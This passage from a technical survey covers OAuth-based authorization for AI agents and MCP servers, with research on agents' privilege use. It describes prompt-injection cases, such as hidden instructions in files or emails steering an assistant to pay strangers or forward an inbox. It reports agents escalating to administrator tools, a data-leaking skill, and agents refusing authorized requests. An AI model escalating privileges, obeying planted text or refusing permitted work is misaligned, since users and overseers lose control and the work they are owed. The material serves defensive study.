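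RFC 9396, published in 2023, replaces the name with a structured description. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give two examples of requests that scopes express poorly: a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant, and read access to one directory with write access to one file. The client puts such limits in a parameter called `authorization_details`. For Maya's correction, and for a payment to the project's printer, it could contain:

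```json
[
  {
    "type": "company-files",
    "permissions": [
      { "path": "/project", "access": ["read"] },
      { "path": "/project/plan.md", "access": ["read", "write"] }
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "supplier-payment",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "recipient": "Northgate Printing",
    "maximum": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" }
  }
]
```

Only the `type` field is required. The standard defines a few common fields, such as `actions` and `locations`, and the API's designer defines the rest. The first object allows 31 pairs of action and file, one read for each of the 30 files and one write, whereas a token with `files:read` and `files:write` allows 8,000.

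The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't support. It asks the user to consent to the details, attaches the approved ones to the token and returns them to the client. The service that receives the token has to enforce them, so the limit has no effect if a payment API ignores `maximum`.

One object covers every combination of the values in its common fields, just as a token exchange request covers every combination of its scopes and services. An object that lists `read` and `write` as actions and `contacts` and `photos` as data types covers all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos can send two objects in the same request, one for each data type.

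More precise requests are also harder to compare. For example, `write` may include `read` at one API but not at another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore provide no general method for deciding whether one request is narrower than another, and an authorization server needs separate rules for each type. This makes it harder to enforce a rule that authority may only shrink as it passes from one party to the next.

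MCP's list of supported standards does not include RFC 9396. Part of the difficulty is again that a general-purpose client can copy a scope name from a refusal but could not fill in a payment API's fields on its own. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from August, would remove this obstacle. When the service refuses a call, it returns the error `insufficient_authorization` and the exact details that the client should request. The client passes these details to the authorization server without having to interpret them.

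Under this draft, the client can also store each token with a reference from the service and check for a matching token before asking the user again. The assistant could then keep one token for the plan and another for the payment, whereas under MCP's union rule it would combine their permissions.

Precise limits can mean more consent pages. Correcting dates in three files could take three consents, unless the server requested access to the whole folder. The server also bases its request on the model's call. If a hidden instruction led the assistant to pay a stranger, the consent page would show the stranger's name and the correct amount, and Maya would have to notice that she had never asked for the payment. Systems that derive permissions from the user's task are designed to catch such a call before the consent page appears.

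## Token exchange in agent systems, 2025 to 2026

Each employee has to consent separately to each tool server, so a company that approves 20 MCP servers for 1,000 employees needs 20,000 consents. When an employee leaves, somebody has to undo that person's connections one by one, and the company may not know about them. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that when two applications connect through ordinary OAuth, the company's identity provider (the service through which employees log in to their applications) cannot see the connection.

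Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets the identity provider make authorization decisions. The MCP project announced in June 2026 that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. It builds on the 2020 token exchange standard. The client exchanges proof of the user's login for a short-lived grant called an ID-JAG (identity assertion JWT authorization grant), then exchanges that grant for an access token at the tool server's authorization server.

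### From Maya's login to an access token

Suppose Maya's company keeps its task lists in a tracker run by an outside vendor. The vendor offers an MCP server for the tracker and runs its own authorization server. Employees already log in to the tracker through the company's identity provider. Maya uses the web version of her assistant, and the connection goes like this:

1. Maya logs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who logged in, meant for the assistant alone.
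2. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider in a token exchange request. It names the tracker's authorization server as the audience, and can also name the MCP server and the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this assistant. It then applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on Maya's group or role. It either refuses or returns an ID-JAG, possibly with fewer scopes than the assistant requested.
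4. The assistant authenticates itself to the tracker's authorization server and presents the ID-JAG. That server checks the grant and applies its own policy. It can refuse, or cut the scopes again.
5. The tracker's authorization server issues an access token, and the assistant presents it to the MCP server with each call.

The grant could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
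  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "tracker-authorization-server",
  "client_id": "assistant-at-tracker",
  "resource": "tracker-mcp-server",
  "scope": "tasks:read",
  "iat": 1785312000,
  "exp": 1785312300,
  "jti": "c41a09"
}
```

The grant's audience is an authorization server, so the MCP server should refuse the grant if someone presents it there directly. The `client_id` identifies the assistant at the tracker and may differ from its identifier at the identity provider. If another program steals the grant and presents it under its own `client_id`, the tracker's authorization server must reject it.

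Maya takes part only in step 1. In step 3 her company decides whether the assistant may act for her at the tracker, and in step 4 the vendor decides what its tokens allow. Parecki and colleagues split the decisions this way because the vendor would lose control over access to its service if the identity provider issued access tokens for the tracker directly.

The draft recommends the flow only for clients that can keep a secret. A desktop assistant can't, so it should send its user through the ordinary consent page. The flow is also meant for services in a different trust domain from the identity provider. An identity provider must not exchange its own ID-JAG for an access token within the same domain, because this could accidentally widen access. If one server handles both logins and access tokens inside Maya's company, it can apply the administrator's policy to the document server without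 an ID-JAG.

The extension is optional and off by default. Anthropic built the first implementation, and in September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* described how to add it to Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. The extension is more settled than ID-JAG, the standard it builds on, which was still a draft in its fourth revision.

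### An administrator in place of the user

Under a central policy, Maya no longer has to judge permissions she may not understand, which was the weakest part of the older arrangement. The Agentic AI Foundation cites consent fatigue and scattered connections that nobody audits as reasons to adopt the extension. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that the consent page was not a very reliable safeguard.

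But when a company removes the consent page, permissions are less closely tied to tasks. An administrator writes the policy for a group of employees before any of them has typed a request, and will usually include whatever the group might need. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that users inherit access from their groups and roles, and that their connectors are ready the first time they open Claude. This is convenient, but an employee who only wants a folder summarised may start with connections to 20 services, and an instruction hidden in the folder can then lead the agent to try all of them.

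Step-up authorization also becomes less useful as a warning. If the central policy allows Maya's group to write, the client could request a new ID-JAG with write access while writing a summary and receive it without her noticing. A company can still require a new login for sensitive services, because the draft lets the identity provider refuse an exchange until the user has logged in again. The provider does this with the `insufficient_user_authentication` error, which MCP has not adopted.

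Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that when a company withdraws an employee's access at the identity provider, the change takes effect immediately across all clients. This is true of new grants, but existing access tokens may keep working because the vendor issued them and its server may not be notified of the change. In the example responses in the ID-JAG draft, the grant lasts 300 seconds and the access token 86,400 seconds (24 hours). With those lifetimes, if the company removes an employee one second after the identity provider issues a grant, the employee's assistant could still redeem it almost five minutes later and keep a working token for another 24 hours.

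These lifetimes are examples, and a vendor can choose shorter ones. With 10-minute access tokens, the longest delay would be about 15 minutes. The draft advises the vendor's authorization server not to issue refresh tokens, so the assistant has to request a new grant from the identity provider, which can refuse.

### A sub-agent between the assistant and the files

An ID-JAG lets the assistant access a tool server. If the tool server then has to call a service that uses a different authorization server, it cannot reuse the grant and has to obtain a new one or use another method. Within one company, the tool server can use ordinary token exchange for further calls.

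Suppose that Maya's assistant no longer reads the project folder itself. It passes the job to a summary agent, a separate program on the company's servers, which calls the document server, which calls the storage API. Maya corrected a date in the plan that morning, so the assistant's token includes write access. The storage API and the document server also recognise a scope for the project folder alone, `files:read:project`. The table shows the token that each service receives:

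| Who presents the token | `aud` | `scope` | Lifetime | `act`, latest actor first | Pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | `summary-agent` | `files:read files:write` | 1 hour | none | 8,000 |
| Summary agent, after one exchange | `document-server` | `files:read:project` | 5 minutes | `summary-agent` | 30 |
| Document server, after a second exchange | `storage-api` | `files:read:project` | 1 minute | `document-server`, `summary-agent` | 30 |

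Maya is the subject of all three tokens. RFC 8693 doesn't require the narrowing, so the authorization server needs a rule for each client. The summary agent may obtain only read-only tokens for the document server, valid for at most five minutes. The document server may obtain only tokens for the storage API, with no added scopes, valid for at most one minute. An attacker who takes over the summary agent gets the assistant's token, which includes the write scope, but can't exchange it for write access at the document server. The assistant would still do better to send a token without the write scope, because the limit then wouldn't depend on one line of policy.

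The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) makes similar recommendations. The coalition is an industry group whose contributors include staff from Google, IBM and Anthropic. The paper says scope should narrow at each hop and must never exceed what the delegating party may do. It also says a company should set a maximum number of hops. The authorization server could enforce this by counting the entries in `act` and refusing any exchange that would exceed the limit. A company can't reliably count hops after a chain leaves it, so the paper advises it to at least limit the scope and lifetime of the tokens it hands over.

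### Drafts for recording who acted

The assistant is missing from the `act` column because it obtained the first token by redeeming an authorization code. That token lists the assistant only as the client, and the exchanged tokens list their own clients instead. The storage API can determine that the document server and the summary agent handled Maya's request, but not which assistant started it.

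Several proposals, published as Internet-Drafts, address gaps like this. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards. A draft expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. A working group that adopts a draft agrees to develop it, but the draft may still change a good deal.

A draft for on-behalf-of authorization of agents, which began as an individual submission in 2025, would identify the agent in the first access token. The client names the agent when it sends Maya to the consent page, so she can see which agent she is authorising. The agent then proves its identity with its own token when it redeems the authorization code. The resulting access token has Maya as its subject and the agent as its actor, and later token exchanges can build on that record.

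ID-JAG has a similar gap. A client may send an actor token with its exchange request, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for processing it to a later profile. They warn that a client could combine a valid token for Maya with a token for an unrelated program and obtain a grant that overstates what that program may do. A separate draft, the actor profile, addresses how to describe actors consistently. Any such profile must specify how the authorization server validates the actor token and decides that the client, the user and the actor belong together. The OAuth working group has adopted ID-JAG, so it is further along than the proposals for actors.

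Neither of these approaches lets a service verify the earlier steps in a chain for itself. The 2026 proposal for cryptographically verifiable actor chains is meant to allow this, but two services that choose different profiles from the proposal may be unable to check each other's chains.

Another approach is transaction tokens, whose basic draft the OAuth working group has adopted. The first service to receive an outside request exchanges the access token for a transaction token that describes that one request. Internal services then pass this token along unchanged. For Maya's summary, the token could record that she asked to read the project folder, and the storage API could refuse a request for any other folder, even one from the document server. An agent extension, which began as an individual submission in 2025, adds fields for the agent and for the person or system that started its work.

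Passing one transaction token through many services resembles token passthrough and has some of the same weakness, because any service along the route can copy the token and present it elsewhere in the company. The damage is smaller if the token is tied to one request and lasts a minute or so. Services also have to authenticate the caller separately, since a transaction token isn't a login credential. The advantage is that the company needs one exchange for the whole route instead of one per hop.

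These drafts overlap, and a company could reasonably wait before building on any of them. A June 2026 Internet-Draft on agent authentication (IETF, 2026) describes how to use existing or well-advanced standards. Under the draft, the user's identity should remain available to the services that make authorization decisions and appear in the audit trail. RFC 8693 already provides for both, though perhaps less rigorously than auditors would like.

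### What an attacker reaches under three designs

Token exchange adds work for the authorization server and for every tool developer. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much more it limits an attacker's reach than simpler ways of connecting a document server to a storage API.

Suppose that 400 employees have connected to the document server at some time, and that 12 of them use it while an attacker controls it for two hours. Each can open 4,000 of the company's 200,000 files, and all of the tokens allow only reading. The server can get its access in one of three ways:

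- **Passthrough:** each employee's token has the shared audience `company-apis`. The document server forwards it to the storage API, and the payroll API would accept it too.
- **Stored tokens:** the document server accepts only tokens issued for itself. It keeps a refresh token for each of the 400 employees, which gives it `files:read` at the storage API.
- **Exchange per call:** the document server again accepts only its own tokens. It exchanges them for one-minute storage tokens with `files:read`, and the authorization server allows it no other target.

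| Failure | Passthrough | Stored tokens | Exchange per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token that Maya's assistant holds | 4,000 files and her payslips, for up to an hour | 4,000 files, only through the document server, for up to an hour | The same as with stored tokens |
| A hidden instruction misleads Maya's assistant | 4,000 files, and her payslips if the assistant can send the token to payroll | 4,000 files | 4,000 files |
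| An attacker controls the document server for two hours | Up to 48,000 files, and whatever 12 people can read in payroll | Up to all 200,000 files, until somebody revokes the tokens | Up to 48,000 files |

The figure of 48,000 is 12 times 4,000, and it is a maximum because colleagues can often open the same files. For a compromised server the table follows from one formula. Let U be the set of users whose credentials the attacker can use, and S the set of services that will accept those credentials. Let A(u, s) be the set of operations on resources that the credential for user u allows at service s. The attacker's reach is then

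R = ⋃ A(u, s), over all u in U and s in S

With passthrough, a break-in exposes only the 12 people who use the server while it lasts, but the attacker can reach payroll as well as the storage API. With stored tokens, the attacker can reach only the storage API, but all 400 people who ever connected are exposed. Token exchange limits both the number of people exposed and the services the attacker can reach. None of the three designs changes what a user's token allows within a service, so a token for Maya can read 4,000 files in each case.

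That is why the row for the misled assistant hardly changes. Token exchange protects Maya from a compromised document server much better than it protects her from her own assistant. The exchange helps against a misled assistant only if it makes A(u, s) smaller. If each token covered one 30-file folder, the assistant could reach 30 files and the compromised server at most 360.

The one-minute limit on storage tokens doesn't lower the figure for the compromised server, because the server can keep exchanging the employee tokens it receives. But the company is more likely to notice the attack than with passthrough, since the authorization server logs every exchange and the storage API can limit how many files one token may fetch.

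The advantage over stored tokens shrinks as a break-in lasts longer. An attacker sees 12 people's tokens in two hours. If the break-in lasts three months, most of the regular users will have sent a token, and only people who have stopped using the server remain protected. Long-lived stored tokens have played a part in large breaches of connected services.

The table also holds only if the exchange policy is correct. A policy that let the document server request tokens for any service would expose payroll for all 12 people, as passthrough does.

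### Latency, outages and outside services

Each exchange adds a network request. If one takes 40 milliseconds and the document server exchanges Maya's token before each of 30 reads, made one after another, her summary takes 1.2 seconds longer. The server can avoid most of this delay by caching a storage token and reusing it until it expires, so one exchange may be enough. But the cache has to keep tokens separate by user, scope and target, or Maya's request could go out with the finance director's token.

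Token exchange makes daily work depend more on the authorization server. With passthrough, an outage prevents new logins, but people who already have a token can keep working. With exchange, work stops within about a minute, when the last storage tokens expire. The server signs the tokens in both designs, so an attacker who steals its signing key can create tokens for anyone at every service that trusts it.

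Token exchange is harder across organisations, because the authorization server in Maya's company cannot issue tokens for an outside vendor's API unless the vendor has agreed to trust it. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes a general method for crossing such boundaries, and ID-JAG is a specific form of it. The client obtains a grant from its own authorization server, presents it to the other organisation's server, and repeats this at each further boundary. Each pair of organisations must first set up trust and match their user accounts. When a vendor has no reason to do this, the document server falls back on a separate consent and a stored refresh token. A company that adopts exchange will therefore probably still have some of the 400-user token stores that exchange was meant to replace.

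Revoking a token also may not end access immediately if the token has already been exchanged. In the route through the summary agent, suppose the company revokes Maya's first token just after the summary agent exchanges it. The second token remains valid for five more minutes. The document server could exchange it in its final second for a storage token that lasts another minute, so access could continue for almost six minutes. In general, the longest delay is the sum of the lifetimes of the later tokens. An authorization server can shorten it by never letting a new token expire later than the one it came from, which would cut the delay here to five minutes.

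The Coalition for Secure AI wants revocation to cascade, so that withdrawing a delegation disables every token derived from it. Its paper proposes a central revocation service that notifies other services through events, and suggests lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegation tokens. For most companies, the short lifetimes are probably the more dependable measure, because tokens expire even if a service never receives the revocation notice.

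### Tokens tied to a key

Sender-constrained tokens address the first row of the table, the stolen token. A common method is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which RFC 9449 defines. It goes like this:

1. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key and includes the public key.
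3. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
4. With every later request, the client sends the token and a new proof that names the HTTP method and the address of the service.
5. The service checks the signature, and checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who copies Maya's token from a log can't produce the proof without the private key. A copied proof is also of little use, because it works only briefly and for one method and address.

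ID-JAG supports the same protection. If a client sends a proof with its exchange request, the identity provider puts the fingerprint into the grant, and the tracker's authorization server must then refuse anyone who presents the grant without a matching proof. Parecki and colleagues warn that an identity provider might ignore the proof and return an unprotected grant in a response that looks the same. The client should therefore open the grant and look for the fingerprint, even though clients usually treat tokens as opaque strings.

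DPoP doesn't protect against a misled assistant, because the client signs the assistant's requests as it would any others. It only partly protects against a compromised document server. An attacker who controls the server can't use Maya's token at another service, because her assistant holds the key. But the server must be able to exchange her token to do its job, so the attacker can exchange it too and use the server's own key with the resulting storage token. The two methods work well together because exchange limits which services a compromised server can reach, and DPoP makes tokens leaked from logs and caches nearly useless.

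### A shared gateway or checks in every server

A company with 20 tool servers can check and exchange tokens at a gateway in front of all the servers or within each server.

A company has to implement a gateway carefully only once. The gateway receives the assistant's token, applies the company's policy, exchanges the token for one that works at the right tool server, and records the decision. Tool developers then have less security code to write and fewer chances to check the wrong audience. The drawback is that an attacker who takes over the gateway has a large reach. If the gateway may exchange tokens for all 20 servers, S is large, and U is also large because everyone's requests go through it. A company can reduce this reach by giving the gateway a separate identity and a narrow exchange policy for each server, provided one break-in doesn't expose all the identities.

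A gateway protects only the traffic that goes through it. If a document server trusts any request from inside the company's network, an attacker who gets into the network can bypass the gateway and call the server directly. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends that gateways never forward the token they received, and that each tool, API and data system enforce policy again. For highly capable agents, a gateway that cannot reach a decision must refuse the request, and the company should have a fallback, such as returning the decision to a person.

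Its main example is an invoice-processing agent with separate credentials for three MCP servers: one to read invoices, one to read purchase orders, and one to make payments within strict limits. When an employee starts a session, the agent can exchange that employee's token for a narrower one at each server. The payment service then applies its own rule, accepting a payment only if the actor is the invoice agent, the user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70.

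This last check can block payments that token exchange alone would allow. If a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the agent to try to pay a new supplier, the token may be valid, but the payment service rejects the payment because the supplier isn't on the approved list. A payment of 4,900 to an approved supplier who is owed nothing would still pass, unless the risk score caught it.

### What official and industry guidance recommends

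The Coalition for Secure AI's earlier paper, *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), gives the most direct advice on tokens. It recommends that MCP servers exchange users' tokens under RFC 8693 instead of forwarding them, drop scopes they do not need (such as write access when the task only involves reading), and use short-lived tokens with DPoP. For finer limits, it recommends Rich Authorization Requests, the structured permissions that MCP has not adopted.

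In April the Coalition for Secure AI, which wrote both papers, reported on questions from a security conference in *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* (2026). The article calls token forwarding "the single most common mistake" in production MCP deployments, but it gives no count, so this is the impression of experienced practitioners, not a measurement. It also extends the advice by recommending a token exchange at every trust boundary.

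The coalition's identity paper is more selective. It sorts agents by capability and risk, and lists token exchange among the controls for highly capable agents that handle sensitive work such as payments or personal data. For a simple agent that answers public questions, it accepts a narrowly limited service account. That seems sensible, because token exchange would add overhead there and protect very little. The paper is less convincing where it allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one service account, although it elsewhere tells companies to eliminate shared accounts. If the summary agent and a dozen others shared an identity, the `act` chain would record the crew without showing which agent had read Maya's files.

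The US National Security Agency (NSA) takes a different approach. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, notes that token passthrough and the handling of token lifetimes are known weaknesses, and that the protocol leaves many details to developers. But its recommendations do not include token exchange. Most of them concern containment and monitoring:

- Separate tools according to the sensitivity of the data they handle, and prefer a local MCP server for private data.
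- Run tools in operating-system sandboxes, and deny each server any files and networks it does not need.
- Send outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses.
- Sign messages, and give them expiry times and protection against replay.
- Log every tool call with its parameters and the identities involved, and scan the network for MCP servers that nobody approved.

The NSA's proposal for signed messages resembles DPoP. A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request, and a signature on the whole message would also cover the tool's arguments, so a program between the assistant and the server couldn't change a folder name in the request. Neither a DPoP proof nor a signature would show whether the assistant chose that folder because of a hidden instruction.

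MCP requires authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens of clients that can't keep their credentials secret, so the NSA's claim that the core specification requires nothing for managing token lifetimes is too broad. The agency's wider complaint is fair, since the protocol sets no maximum lifetime for an access token and makes authorization itself optional.

The agency also cautions that gateways that inspect MCP traffic for injected instructions are limited and still maturing, and it advises care when they handle sensitive data. This caution applies to inspecting text, which is much harder than checking a token's audience or exchanging a token. A company could rely on a gateway for token checks without trusting it to recognise a malicious document.

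There is much wider agreement that a tool server should not forward the token it receives than on how it should get a token for the downstream API. MCP requires a separate token for that API but doesn't specify how to get it, and its enterprise extension uses token exchange only to obtain a grant for the tool server. The security company Oleria therefore overstates MCP's adoption of RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, when it argues in *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* that MCP, Amazon, Uber and the Coalition for Secure AI have independently converged on it. The NSA's guidance doesn't fit that claim either.

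## Fitting permissions to each task, 2025 to 2026

Token exchange can give the document server a token for 30 files instead of 4,000, but only if a person or program has worked out that Maya's request concerns those 30. This step matters more because, in tests published in 2026, most models did not reliably use a less powerful tool when it was enough.

### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools. Three tools have limited access, and three have more, such as an administrator's override or direct access to a database. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a stronger one. The weaker tools return a temporary error on the first call and work on the second, while the stronger tools work immediately.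 The agent has five turns, and it fails if it calls a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, submitted the enrolment through the adviser's system and got an error with instructions to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks, although it could have retried or gone through the registrar.

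Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Many failures followed an error. GPT-5.2 failed in 53 scenarios. It chose a stronger tool straight away in only five of them, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test scenarios, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

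### Showing the agent how powerful a tool is

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy in October. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 9/10]". In other runs, they added an instruction to use the minimum permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same level of privilege first. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, where they cut the failure rate by 19.3 points:

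| What the model received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

As a control, the researchers added labels in the same format that gave only a response time. These labels did not significantly reduce failures on any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege.

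However, the labels mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. In one scenario, where the agent had to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B with labels tried each weaker tool once, got an error each time and then used a stronger tool. The benchmark doesn't count this as a failure, although a second call to any of the three weaker tools would have worked. When the model also had the instruction, it called the first tool again and finished the task.

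Labels and instruction together raised the share of scenarios finished without a stronger tool on seven of the eight models, compared with no help. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone did better on this measure. Claude rarely used a stronger tool under any condition, but without help it completed only 19.9% of scenarios. It usually tried each weaker tool once and then reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the user to do the job.

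The labels in this experiment perfectly separated weaker tools from stronger ones, but labels in practice will not. When the researchers replaced 30% of the label values with random ones, most of the benefit remained on the two small models they tested. A model may also follow a wrong label, so a malicious tool server could mislead it by describing a powerful tool as harmless. If the server's developer isn't trusted, someone else needs to supply the labels.

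### Limits written into a skill

Many agents also use skills, which are reusable bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by giving them a request and a list of 20 skills, several of which could often do the job. The models failed to pick a suitably limited skill in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. In a separate test, each model received a skill's full document, including its limits, and chose tools to carry it out. Failure rates in that test were 45.2% to 66.6%.

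The models failed to choose a suitable skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the wording of the request made the necessary access fairly explicit, and in 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a broader scope than the task needed. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat a skill's written limits as advice.

The tool-selection figures somewhat overstate how often models took too much power. They include empty or unreadable answers, which account for 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6%. The benchmark also counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even an extra read-only tool.

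ToolPrivBench and its follow-up used simulated tools, and in FORTIS the models only named the tools they would use. Newer models have appeared since, and the follow-up itself tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used Sonnet 5.5 to draft its labels. The rates also depend on the set-up, since Llama-3.1-8B failed in 55.9% of ToolPrivBench scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the follow-up. The effect of temporary errors is better established. In the follow-up, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool too early in 56.6% of scenarios with such errors, but used a stronger tool at all in only 8.1% of scenarios without them.

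In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590 of them (9.6%) took actions that a user's task did not permit or need. One skill, meant to chart a user's sessions of focused work, also included instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the machine's command history. An agent that followed the skill correctly would leak data.

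An agent can also be too cautious. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests. In each pair, the request was the same but only one version was authorized. Although the models received the user's permissions and a verified label for the source of each document, they handled both versions correctly in only 49% of pairs and failed 37% of authorized requests. An outside check can limit the harm an agent does, but even a perfect one that blocked every unauthorized call would have raised the 49% only to 63%, because it can't make a model do something it has declined to do.

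### A policy that changes during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools. An ordinary program compares every call with the current policy, a set of rules about tool names and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

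In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The policy then develops like this:

| Policy | What the agent has just learned | What the policy allows | How the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Searching for an email with that sender and subject | First policy |
| P2 | Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also reading the 20 latest emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Somebody must approve it |
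| P3 | The user's Slack name is `alice` | Slack messages only to `alice` | Automatically |
| P4 | The 20 emails, one with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | The same as P3 | No change |
| P5 | An error, because the agent tried to forward the inbox and Progent blocked the call | The same as P4 | No change |

The hidden instruction could fool both the agent and the language model that updates the policy. The model might then propose a rule that allows sending email after the third step. Before any change takes effect, Progent checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Changes that allow such a call need approval, and the rest take effect automatically. A hidden instruction therefore can't widen the policy without approval, although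 whoever approves changes can still make a mistake.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated emails, bank records and other data, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful as before on both benchmarks. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

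The approval step is the weak point. The legitimate change to P2 and the attack both came from text in emails, so an approver has to recognise that the user asked the agent to follow Alice's email but not the stranger's. Progent can also approve every change automatically, which would remove the protection. The solver can't detect that the first policy was too wide, because it compares each policy only with the one before it.

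### Permissions derived from the task itself

PAuth moves the check to the services that carry out the calls. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that even very narrow scopes cannot describe some tasks. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of the balance at one bank from an account at another, nobody knows the amount in advance, so no scope or fixed limit can specify it.

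Under PAuth, submitting the task authorizes the calls that it implies and no others. With a balance of $400 at Citi and an account at Chase, the payment would go like this:

1. The user reviews the task and submits it, and both banks receive it.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the task into the call it should expect. Chase expects a payment to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
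3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a signed record of where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 and includes Citi's record.
5. Chase checks the signature and the sum, then makes the payment. If the agent had asked for $101 or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user first.

No one has to trust the agent with the calculation. It can't change the balance because it can't forge Citi's signature, and it keeps no permission to make another payment next week.

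Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used a different tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. In their simulation of ordinary OAuth permissions, every call that changed only an amount or recipient went through. The tests measured whether requests were correctly accepted or blocked, not how often an agent would complete a task on its own.

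The researchers built the benchmark themselves and assumed that each task was unambiguous and that the user had reviewed it carefully. Every service also needs a language model that translates the task correctly. Four models made no errors on the test cases taken from AgentDojo, but the researchers expect some errors on harder tasks. Because PAuth blocks unexpected calls, most errors should lead to an extra question for the user. A more practical obstacle is that thousands of services would have to adopt PAuth, while a company can install Progent without changing anyone else's service.

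PAuth would also be a poor fit for the request to follow Alice's email. The banks could work out the payment from the task, but no one could predict from the user's request that the email will ask for a message on Slack. The agent would presumably have to go back to the user for permission, as Progent does.

### Fewer tools at each step

A simpler method is to change which tools the agent can use as it works. Parkinson and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, a 2026 system that restricts the tools it exposes at each step. When Maya asks for a summary, for example, her assistant could start with only the tools for listing and reading files. It would then have no tool for carrying out a hidden instruction to share the folder.

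*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) adds a condition to this kind of filter. Even if a tool is useful for the next step, it may be too dangerous to offer until there is trusted evidence that somebody authorized its use. If Maya asked the assistant to share the finished summary, her confirmation could unlock the sharing tool, but a sentence in one of the 30 files could not.

Hiding a tool doesn't by itself stop an agent from calling it, because a model may know or guess the name of a tool that is missing from its list. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that calls to a hidden tool still need to be checked. The filter also controls only whole tools, so a file-reading tool can still open all 4,000 files unless something restricts its arguments or the token it uses.

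Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda built a checkpoint that also filters what a tool returns. If Maya may see a customer record but her assistant doesn't need the customer's bank details, the checkpoint can remove them before the record reaches the model. In tests with four models and simulated business software, agents that relied on instructions alone exposed protected data or took a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials. With the checkpoint, the rate fell to 0.2%.

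With this protection, the share of tasks the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. However, the agents had previously finished some of the lost tasks by breaking a rule, and the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 points in the paired comparison. A company that tracked only completed tasks would miss that improvement and think the checkpoint had made its agents worse.

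### A budget for extra permissions

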